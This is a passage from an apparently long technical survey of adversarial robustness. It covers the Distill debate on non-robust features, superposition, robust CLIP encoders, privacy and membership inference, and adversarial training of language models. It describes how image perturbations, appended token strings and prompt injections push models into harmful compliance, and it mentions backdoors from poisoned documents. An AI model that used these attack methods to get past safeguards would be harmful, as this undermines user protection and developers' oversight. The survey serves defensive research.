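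Changing the training data alone therefore produced some robustness, though far less than adversarial training does. Attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps barely changed the result, so weak attacks probably don't explain the robustness.

### The Distill debate

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the relabelling result with their own code. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports no failed replications, and the disagreement was about what the result means.

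Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the version with random targets has a flaw. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. It is initially unrelated to the random labels, but if the attack pushes it by 0.1 towards each target, a faint correlation appears, and a new network can learn from it. Using only ten robust features, Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target images, and it classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly. The same method scored 6.81%, below chance, on the next-class images, where the visible content contradicts the label and a push of 0.1 cannot reverse a feature of size 1. The 63.3% therefore overstates what non-robust features can do alone, but this objection does not apply to the 43.7%.

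In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the perturbations are unnecessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, each labelled with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the test set. In a variant, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, and a network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of handwritten digits. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, so the new network partly copies the old one.

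Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this description in *Discussion and Author Responses*, but not the objection. If a half-trained network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network can learn the association from that mistake. The copied association helps on the test set only because it holds in real photographs. On this view, copying works because the first network's features are useful, as the original paper claimed.

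The most serious challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The attack pushes an image towards the target class for one network while keeping ten other networks confident in the correct label. This should cancel out patterns that all the networks have learned from the data, leaving only the peculiarities of the attacked network. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, about as often as standard PGD (99.6%). But they caused a newly trained network to make the same mistake only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment, a network trained on these examples scored 2.5% on ordinary images, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD examples.

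Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile patterns. The task was to distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. When a network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 altered its prediction on almost every image. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network.

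Engstrom, Ilyas and the rest of the original team replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their point was that some adversarial examples would remain even if the defects in models were fixed. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of why attacks transfer between networks, because the examples without useful features did not transfer. They had reported a similar link in their own paper, where they compared five network designs. The designs that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network.

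The debate showed that both kinds of adversarial example exist and that standard attacks find many of the kind that uses real patterns. How strongly networks rely on those patterns depends on the set-up. In Nakkiran's replication with PGD and the ℓ∞ budget, the new network gave the next class's label more often (40.4%) than the correct one (23.7%), the opposite of the original result.

The experiments also don't identify the patterns, which may be meaningful to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers.

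### Readable gradients, reconstructed images and transfer

If adversarial training stops a network from relying on non-robust features, its internal workings should become easier for people to interpret. One way to check is to plot the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the loss. For an ordinary network, this plot looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues observed that it looks more meaningful to people when the network is robust.

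Ilyas and colleagues derived a similar effect for two classes with normally distributed features. The best ordinary classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. In the example with two measurements, the weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20, so the gradient points almost entirely along the fragile measurement, at 76 degrees to the line between the class averages. In a slightly simplified version of the problem, robust training replaces each variance s with

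s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. If 1/λ is 0.1, the weights become 0.84 and 1.46, and the angle falls to 49 degrees. Robust training treats the fragile measurement as much noisier than it is, and the gradient turns towards the direction in which the classes visibly differ.

People can also recognise images reconstructed from a robust network's representations. Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until the network represented it like a chosen photograph. The result resembled the photograph with a robust network but not with an ordinary one, even though the ordinary network represented the two images alike. An ordinary network's representation evidently leaves much of what a person would see undetermined. Classifiers trained on the robust network's reconstructions also did better, scoring 84.1% on ordinary test images, compared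 with 45.6% for those trained on the ordinary network's reconstructions.

Robust representations may also be more useful for new tasks. Developers often train a network on a large dataset such as ImageNet and then adapt it to a smaller one, a practice called transfer learning. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study led by Hadi Salman in which adversarially trained networks transferred better than standard ones, even though they are usually less accurate on ImageNet itself. A possible reason is that some fragile patterns predict labels in one dataset but not in another.

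Style transfer repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting by matching the values in a network's layers. In the Distill debate, Reiichiro Nakano found that it works with an adversarially trained ResNet, though it fails with an ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues then measured each layer's sensitivity as the largest change that a small perturbation can cause in its output, divided by the typical difference between its outputs for two images. VGG and AlexNet, two older networks that also work for style transfer, have early layers almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet, and style transfer failed when it used only their later, less robust layers. The researchers judged the pictures by eye, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

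### Features that share directions

A rival explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to how a network stores features rather than to the features themselves. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron values. With more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is usually harmless because a typical input activates only a few features, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.2, the target appears to rise by 50 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.5.

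*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this in very small networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. When most features are zero on most inputs, these networks store more features than they have dimensions. As they began to do so, their vulnerability to attack more than tripled and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper leaves open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

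*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended the test to networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Greater superposition again made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis then examined ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. Superposition cannot be measured directly in these networks, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's values using a small number of learned features. The autoencoders were more accurate for robust networks, which suggests less interference. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351. Both results are consistent with the hypothesis, but neither shows that superposition makes real networks vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in these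 networks.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made more precise predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In small networks, they calculated the most damaging perturbation from the feature directions, and PGD found nearly the same one, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the training data forced the networks into the same arrangement of feature directions, and 5% of the time when the arrangement could vary. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

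They also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions strongly predicted how an attack would affect the classes it did not target (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have enough dimensions for ten classes and are still easy to fool, so interference between class directions probably explains little of their weakness, though interference in earlier layers might explain more.

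Bereska and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. They measured how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, and converted this to an effective number of features. Four equally active features count as 4, but if one accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Adversarial training reduced this number when the task was hard or the network small. When the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, adversarial training increased the number and made the network more robust, so a network can become more robust without reducing superposition.

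### Predictions that separate the two accounts

The relabelling experiment does not show which of these explanations is correct. Gorton and Lewis argue that a perturbation that works through interference still activates combinations of useful features, so a new network could learn from it. Under both explanations, attacks should also transfer between networks trained on similar data.

The two explanations differ on what would remove the weakness. A network that gives every feature its own direction should be safe if the weakness comes from interference, but if it comes from fragile patterns in the data, the network should still be vulnerable as long as it uses those patterns. On Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

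Their small networks behaved as the superposition account predicts, but the task contained no fragile patterns, since every input value was real evidence for its class. The experiment therefore shows that interference alone can make a network vulnerable. The opposite case is the 2014 linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, which attacks almost always fooled even though it has no hidden layer in which to pack features. Neither fragile patterns nor interference is necessary for vulnerability, and a real network may well have both.

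Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the accounts. In a small network with 100 features, Elimadi made 30 strong and 70 weak to represent robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of them. On this account, a network gives up fragile features, so it has fewer to store and needs less superposition. But the design made this outcome likely. The attack could move an input by a distance of about 1, while no weak feature could exceed 0.2, so an attacker could easily erase or fake any of them. The account also does not explain why Bereska and colleagues sometimes saw the number of features grow.

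### Robust image encoders for vision-language models

Robust representations are directly useful in language models that accept images. In these models, an image encoder converts a picture into a representation that the language model processes along with the user's text. Many use the encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. LLaVA, for example, connects CLIP's encoder to the language model Vicuna. An attacker who slightly alters a picture can change its representation and make the model describe something that is not there or comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

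*Robust CLIP* (2024) addresses this by retraining only the encoder. Its method, FARE, uses adversarial examples without labels to train the encoder to keep the original encoder's representations. Because the language model was trained on those representations, developers can swap in the robust encoder without retraining the rest of the system. *Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) uses a different label-free method and reports greater robustness than earlier versions of CLIP, while preserving an image's meaning equally well or better. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also places its encoder in LLaVA and tests it on captions and questions about attacked images.

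The main risk, as with robust classifiers, is lower accuracy on clean images. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) therefore trains two encoders, for ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and uses the more robust one against jailbreaks. Training requires ten PGD steps for each image, but *Robust CLIP* describes the extra computation as small because the language model stays unchanged.

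A robust encoder protects only the image input. *Robust CLIP* notes that the text input needs its own defence, and that it did not test how the new encoder affects the model's ability to follow instructions. The encoder is also trained only against image changes within a perturbation budget, but a user attempting a jailbreak can upload any picture. If a picture openly displays written instructions, an encoder that represents it faithfully will pass them on to the language model.

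## Theorems and measurements on robustness and privacy

A robust classifier gives the same answer after a small change to an image, and a private training method produces nearly the same model after a change to one person's record. Both properties limit how much an output can depend on part of an input, and several theorems derive one from the other. Yet measurements on image networks show that adversarial training makes it easier to tell which images a network was trained on. These results are compatible because the theorems concern changes to a test input, while the measurements concern changes to the training set.

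### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure A, such as a training algorithm that adds noise. It requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(ε_DP) × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The guarantee is called pure if δ is zero and approximate if δ is a small positive number. Suppose a hospital trains a model with ε_DP = 0.1 and δ = 0, and without one patient's record the model would have a 20% chance of reaching an embarrassing conclusion about that patient. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, including the record can raise the chance to at most 22.1%.

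The privacy parameter ε_DP is unrelated to the perturbation budget ε. A defence is stronger if it works at a larger ε, whereas a smaller ε_DP is a stronger guarantee because it limits more tightly how much the probability of a result may change.

### Pixels as records

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) applied this definition to a single test image. Its method, PixelDP, treats the image as the dataset and its pixels as the records, and measures the difference between two images by a norm instead of counting the records that differ.

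PixelDP adds random noise to the image or to the output of an early layer. The noise is proportional to the size of attack the developer wants to withstand, and to the most that a change of a given size in the image can alter the values where the noise is added. Later layers cannot undo the guarantee, because further computation on a private result cannot make it less private. The classifier averages its scores over many draws of the noise and chooses the label with the highest average.

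If δ is zero, an attack within the budget can divide the leading label's average score, s_A, by at most e^(ε_DP) and multiply the runner-up's, s_B, by at most the same factor. The answer therefore cannot change if

s_A > e^(2ε_DP) × s_B + (1 + e^(ε_DP)) × δ,

where the last term covers the case of a positive δ. With ε_DP = 0.5, δ = 0 and scores of 0.75 and 0.20, the right-hand side is 0.54, so the prediction has a certificate. The attack could lower the leading score to 0.45 and raise the other to 0.33, but no further. (As in randomized smoothing, the program has to estimate both averages from samples.)

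Randomized smoothing later gave a much tighter bound for the same kind of classifier. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.64. The PixelDP condition certifies only about 0.2 with the standard privacy formula for normally distributed noise and the most favourable ε_DP and δ.

PixelDP's noise hides pixels of the test image rather than training records, so it does not protect the people in the training data. Private training does not reliably protect against adversarial examples. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites two 2021 studies in which aspects of private training made models easier to attack, and a 2023 analysis showing that private models can also be robust.

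### Poisoning a private learner

When the records are training examples, differential privacy limits what poisoning can do. Changing k records is the same as changing one record at a time, k times, so with δ = 0 the probability of any outcome changes by a factor of at most e^(k × ε_DP), a property called group privacy. With ε_DP = 0.1 and ten changed records, that factor is e, or about 2.7. If a model misclassifies a certain input in 1% of training runs, ten poisoned records can raise that to at most about 2.7%. With 47 records the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the misclassification rate.

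*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives a similar limit for an attacker trying to move the model toward a target. If J is the average remaining distance to the target, measured by any non-negative cost, then changing k records cannot reduce J to less than e^(−k × ε_DP) times its original value. With ε_DP = 0.1, halving J takes at least seven records, and reducing it to a hundredth takes at least 47. If δ is positive, the guarantee is weaker, and an attacker who changes enough records might reduce J to zero.

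In experiments on two private learning methods, the attacker knew the whole training set and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise drawn. The attacks worked once the attacker could change enough records, though they did less damage than the theorem permits. Ma and colleagues suggest that differential privacy may protect better than the theorem implies, but a stronger attack might do as much damage as the theorem allows.

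The bound covers probabilities over many training runs, so unlike partition aggregation, it cannot certify the predictions of one finished model. Poisoning can also make a model leak more.

### From robust estimators to private ones and back

A private method is automatically robust to a few altered records because of a property called group privacy. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, and Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, independently found a general way to turn a robust method into a private one. Their results concern statistical estimation, such as inferring a population's average from a sample. An estimator is robust if its answer stays close to the truth even after an attacker replaces some of the sample.

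To make a robust estimator private, they choose the answer at random. For each possible answer t, let c(t) be the smallest number of records that someone would have to change to make the robust estimator return t. In the version by Asi and colleagues, the private estimator returns t with probability proportional to

exp(−ε_DP × c(t)/2).

This is private because changing one record changes every c(t) by at most one. Each term therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(ε_DP/2), and so does the sum the terms are divided by to get probabilities. So each probability changes by a factor of at most e^(ε_DP).

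Robustness makes the random answer accurate. Suppose the answer is an age in whole years from 0 to 100, the estimator returns 40, and ε_DP = 1. If moving the estimate by each further year takes five more altered records, the private estimator returns exactly 40 about 85% of the time. If a single altered record could change the estimate to any age, the private estimator would return 40 less than 2% of the time.

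Asi and colleagues prove that the private estimator's error is at most four times the robust one's error bound, provided that the robust one tolerates at least

(2/ε_DP) × (d × ln(R/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β))

altered records. Here d is the number of quantities to estimate, R the largest size the answer can have, α₀ a chosen precision no coarser than the robust estimator's error, and β the robust estimator's chance of failure. (The private estimator may fail twice as often.) With ε_DP = 1, R = 100, α₀ = 1 and β = 1%, estimating one quantity requires tolerance of 19 altered records, a small share of a large sample. Estimating 1,000 quantities at once requires tolerance of about 9,240, which would be most of a sample of 10,000.

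When only a few quantities are being estimated, the smallest error that any private estimator can achieve matches, up to a logarithmic factor, the smallest error possible when an attacker alters about 1/ε_DP records. In higher dimensions, the general method for turning robust estimators into private ones can lose accuracy. Hopkins and colleagues show that it still gives optimal private estimators for several important problems, but that it is inefficient for estimating an average when the error must be small in every coordinate.

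The equivalence depends on several conditions. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) notes that robustness guarantees assume data from a reasonable distribution, while privacy must hold for every possible dataset. Privacy also requires that ordinary records, not just outliers, have little influence. The random choice of answer provides this, but for pure privacy the possible answers must lie within a known range. Without one, only approximate privacy is possible. In that case, Hopkins and colleagues require an estimator that is stable on every dataset it does not reject, and Asi and colleagues first run a private test of whether the data are well behaved.

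Computing c(t) is also difficult because it in principle involves every possible altered dataset. Hopkins and colleagues found efficient versions for some problems, including estimating the mean and covariance of a normal distribution, but no efficient method is available for all robust estimators.

The reverse direction, from privacy to robustness, is weak for the amounts of corruption that robust statistics usually considers. If an attacker alters 5% of 10,000 records and ε_DP is 0.1, the group-privacy factor is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. A private estimator is then robust only if its chance of failure before the corruption was far smaller than one in 10^21. Hopkins and colleagues note that most private estimators that run efficiently do not meet this requirement, though theirs have exponentially small failure rates. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses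 both directions, one to build private algorithms and the other to prove that some private estimation problems are computationally hard.

### Membership inference on adversarially trained networks

None of these theorems implies that adversarial training protects privacy, because adversarial training makes a network resist changes to test images, not changes to the training set. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that it usually weakens privacy. They tested this with membership inference, working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained on a hospital's records, for example, anyone in the training data was once a patient there.

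The basic attack classifies an image as training data if the network's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. A second version first alters the image with PGD and then measures the confidence. Certified training allows a third, which uses the verification method's lower bound on the confidence. Half of the test cases came from the training set, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Song and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, but a real attacker would have to estimate it, for example by training similar models.

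The table gives the accuracy of the most successful of these attacks on each network. The perturbation budget was 0.1 for the clothing images and 8/255 for the other two datasets.

| Training method | Yale Face (38 people) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.85% | 57.12% | 57.43% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 68.83% | 64.49% | 75.67% |
| TRADES | 65.59% | 58.83% | 67.08% |
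| Certified training with interval bounds | 76.05% | 52.67% | Not tested |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with PGD raised the attacker's advantage over guessing from 7.4 to 25.7 percentage points, about 3.5 times as much.

Song and colleagues attribute the leak to memorisation. Adversarial training makes the network give the same answer throughout a small region around every training image, which makes the network depend more on those images. Much of this robustness does not carry over to new images, which is the robust overfitting described earlier. The CIFAR-10 network classified 96.08% of attacked training images correctly but only 46.61% of attacked test images, so an attacker can learn a lot about whether an image was in the training set by checking whether the network remains confident when that image is attacked.

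Further experiments support this explanation. Adversarially perturbing only half of the training images, instead of all of them, reduced the best attack's accuracy from 75.67% to 67.20%. The attack's accuracy also rose with the perturbation budget, from 66.54% at 2/255 to 72.43% at 4/255 and 75.67% at 8/255. Song and colleagues then removed 60 training images, ten at a time, and retrained. The robust network's confidence in the removed images changed more than the ordinary network's.

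The exception in the table is also consistent with this. On the clothing images, the network with certified training reached less than 90% accuracy even on its training data, so it had memorised little that an attacker could detect. Another certified method, used on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, few enough for the network to fit, raised inference accuracy from 71.50% with ordinary training to as much as 78.50%.

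### Confirmations and exceptions

Later experiments confirmed the basic finding. *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020) found that on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, membership inference became more accurate as networks became more robust. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) compared networks trained with and without particular images. Adversarial training made networks memorise many images that ordinary training did not, but had little effect on memorisation of the unusual images that ordinary networks already memorised.

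Robust networks may also reveal more about the general properties they have learned. In *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (2023), an attacker inferred the gender of the people a face recognition model had learned to identify. The attack was right 96.62% of the time for adversarially trained models and 93.08% for ordinary ones, although the robust models were about five points less accurate at identifying people. The paper suggests that robust models leak more because they rely on features that people can recognise. Overfitting is a weaker explanation because gender is a general property of a person's photographs, not a detail of one training image.

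The trade-off is not universal, however. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, studied a linear classifier on two classes whose features have means of μ and −μ and a standard deviation of σ. Hayes measured the loss gap, which is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on training data. A larger gap makes membership inference easier. From Hayes's formulas, the gap after robust training divided by the gap after ordinary training is

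exp(−nε(ε + 2μ)/(2σ²)) + exp(nε(2μ − ε)/(2σ²)) − 1,

where n is the number of training examples and ε the perturbation budget. With μ = σ = 1 and four examples, a budget of 0.5 makes the gap about 3.6 times as large, while a budget of 2 makes it almost disappear. But a budget of 2μ lets an attacker turn a typical example of one class into a typical example of the other, so this gain in privacy occurs where robustness has little meaning. Hayes accepts that point and replies that the analysis concerns only privacy and clean accuracy.

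The experiments on photographs are more relevant. With only 200 to 500 CIFAR-10 training images and the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, adversarially trained networks leaked less about their training data than ordinary ones. As the training set grew, leakage fell faster in ordinary networks, and with the full dataset they leaked less than adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training therefore does not always increase leakage, but it did at the dataset size people actually use.

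If overfitting is the main cause, reducing it should also reduce leakage. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) likewise attributes the leakage to overfitting in robust models, and tests combining private and adversarial training. Training on generated images also reduces overfitting, so the 2019 figures probably overstate how much the leading robust networks now leak about any single photograph.

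Attack accuracy can also exaggerate the practical risk. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) re-examined a leading attack that compares a model's output on a record with the outputs of other models trained with and without it. When developers used standard methods against overfitting, or started from a pretrained model, the attack lost much of its advantage and the models were no less accurate. The records it flagged most confidently also varied from run to run, although its overall ranking of records remained informative.

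The share of members among the records tested also affects how often a flagged record is really a member. Suppose an attack flags 1% of members and 0.1% of non-members. If half of the records tested are members, 91% of the flagged records are members, but if only one in a hundred is a member, the figure drops to 9%.

### Memorised text in language models

Language models can leak training data by repeating it. Hayes cites a 2019 study in which researchers extracted secrets such as credit card numbers from a language model just by querying it. Hayes also cites other work showing that models' internal representations of a text reveal sensitive parts of it.

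Membership inference is much harder to test on these models. Rando and colleagues explain that web-scale training data contain many copies and near-copies, so it is often unclear what counts as a member. A model may know much of the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and Wikipedia without having trained on the books. Developers also rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to collect texts that they believe the model has not seen. If these texts are newer than the training data, an attack may appear to succeed only because it detects their date. Retraining the same model without the text in question would be a clean solution, but it costs far too much for a large model.

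In 2025, a team led by Jamie Hayes avoided these problems by training its own language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on known samples of public web text. The strongest attack did better than chance, but in realistic settings it ranked a random training text above a random unseen one less than 70% of the time. This is good evidence that, for models of that size, it is usually hard to tell whether a text was in web-scale training data. Leading models are far larger, and a model could still recite particular passages even if the attack's average success rate is low.

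### Training language models with differential privacy

A developer can limit memorisation by training with differential privacy. At each step, the training algorithm caps each example's gradient at a fixed length, so that no single example has much influence, and then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. The noise makes learning less efficient, and compensating for it takes very large batches and more computation.

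In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its guarantee is ε_DP ≤ 2, with a δ of about one in ten billion, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google detected no memorisation when it prompted the model with the beginnings of training texts. The privacy training greatly reduced the model's capability. By Google's account, it performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

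The guarantee is also limited because it covers single sequences, not people or facts. One sequence can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e², or about 7.4. For information that appears in ten sequences, the limit rises to e^20, or nearly 500 million, which is too high to offer useful protection. The theorem also would not rule out a backdoor planted with 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough in the 2025 pretraining study.

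## Controlled experiments on language models

Experiments on language models that write free text lack the fixed labels and perturbation budgets of image tests. Some researchers therefore turn language models into classifiers, while others test models that write freely and accept a less exact measure of success.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that research on attacking and defending language models is making no progress. They say its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of image classifiers, which also remain unsolved.

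One reason is that attackers have more freedom. Anyone who can download a model can retrain it, delete parts of it, or give it any prompt. Researchers had no reason to study such changes in image classifiers, because an attacker who can retrain a classifier can just make it inaccurate. With a language model, an attacker who wants dangerous instructions may not care if the model loses its other abilities.

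If a language model judges which answers are harmful, a defence that uses a similar model as a filter can score almost perfectly, because the judge misses the same harmful answers as the filter. Evaluations also need to measure usefulness, since a model that refuses every request is safe but worthless. This is hard because no fixed test covers everything people use a general assistant for.

Prompt injections are easier to score than jailbreaks. If the attacker wants an agent (a model that can use tools such as email) to send a message, the tester can check whether the agent sent it. But a realistic test needs a simulated workplace with working tools, which takes a lot of work to build and extend.

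The paper also sets out four opposing views:

- The field may look stuck only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues reply that researchers who cannot solve narrow, well-defined problems have little hope of solving the broad ones.
- Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply with the same objection that *LLM Censorship* raised against filters, that users can obtain harmful content in other words or in harmless-looking parts.
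- Several imperfect safeguards together may reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but object that their complexity and secrecy prevent rigorous outside tests.
- Newer models are harder to attack than older ones. The reply is that typical attacks fail more often, but determined attackers still get harmful answers from most models.

People disagree over the last point partly because they count different things. Newer models do give fewer harmful answers overall, but a developer who must prevent even a single catastrophic answer cannot rely on that improvement. Comparing newer models with older ones also can't show why the newer ones are harder to attack, because they differ in size, training and safeguards all at once.

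### Model size, adversarial training and the balance of compute

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) separated some of these factors in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They replaced the last layer of each language model with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the model on 20,000 examples of a task. The six tasks were detecting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, choosing the more harmless of two chatbot conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and finding the longer of two words.

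The experiments used two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models, whose training data is published, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The more capable Qwen2.5 models, tested on four of the tasks, ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Automated attacks added a short string of tokens to each text without changing which answer was correct. The researchers counted how often an attack changed a model's answer from right to wrong.

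Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. An attack on film review classification fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool on spam detection than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on a word-length task. In a separate test of whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests, larger models were consistently more robust, but those models had already received safety training.

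Adversarial training helped much more. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool and trained it on a mixture of clean and attacked texts. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved.

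Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round required more. Training preserved any initial lead they had but did not widen it. Larger models had a clearer advantage against attacks that differed from those used in training. After training on strings at the end of the text, they kept most of their robustness when the string appeared slightly earlier, while smaller models improved slowly or not at all. No model was reliably protected when the string came at the beginning.

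Howe and colleagues then estimated, for each amount of adversarial training on the spam task, how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one text. When attacker computation was plotted against training computation on logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, an attacker only has to double their computation when the defender quadruples theirs. If both sides double their computation, attacks therefore succeed more often.

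Larger models shifted the curve in the defender's favour. If the trend continues, an attack could eventually require more resources than the defence, but this is a long extrapolation from models of at most 12 billion parameters. It also assumes that attackers keep adding short strings, although a real spammer can rewrite the whole message. The results are most relevant to guard classifiers.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

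For a model that writes answers, the inner step of the min-max objective searches for the most damaging prompt. R2D2, the first method to improve robustness this way, needed about 2,570 passes through the model to compute one adversarial example.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues searched over embeddings instead. A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. Unlike tokens, these numbers can change by tiny amounts, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. Ten steps took 20 passes through the model, and training needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

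For a harmful request x, let y be a refusal, ŷ a harmful answer, and δ the change to the embeddings, within an ℓ2 budget, that makes ŷ most likely. The main version of the method minimises

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u),

averaged over the training examples, where x_u is an ordinary request and y_u a good answer to it. The first term rewards refusing under attack and the second penalises the harmful answer. The third keeps the model useful, since refusing everything would otherwise be an easy way to lower the loss.

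The altered embeddings need not match any real token, so it was unclear whether this training would help against real prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it helped on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. One jailbreak method succeeded 40% of the time against the R2D2 model and 10% against a comparable model trained on embeddings, but the same method still succeeded often against two of the five models. A variant of the training made one model resist every attack in the main tests, but these used only 40 harmful requests, so the attacks' true success rate could be as high as about 7%.

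They also found a flaw in how researchers had measured usefulness. The R2D2 model scored well on standard knowledge tests, which leave out chat formatting. In a chat, it refused harmless requests such as "Tell me a story", because its refusals depended on the grammar of a request as well as its content. The models trained on embeddings refused far fewer harmless requests, though they still lost some general ability.

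Later work has tried to close the gap between embeddings and real text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds attacks made of real tokens while using a similar amount of compute. It also cites a theoretical result that training on added strings of one length can protect against strings whose length grows with the square of the training length. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies continuous adversarial training using a theory of how models learn from examples in a prompt.

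### Hidden layers and circuit breakers

Latent adversarial training makes the changes deeper in the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) altered the internal values at four layers to steer the model towards a harmful answer, while training it to refuse anyway. They expected later layers to be a better place to remove a behaviour because the values there encode more abstract features than words do.

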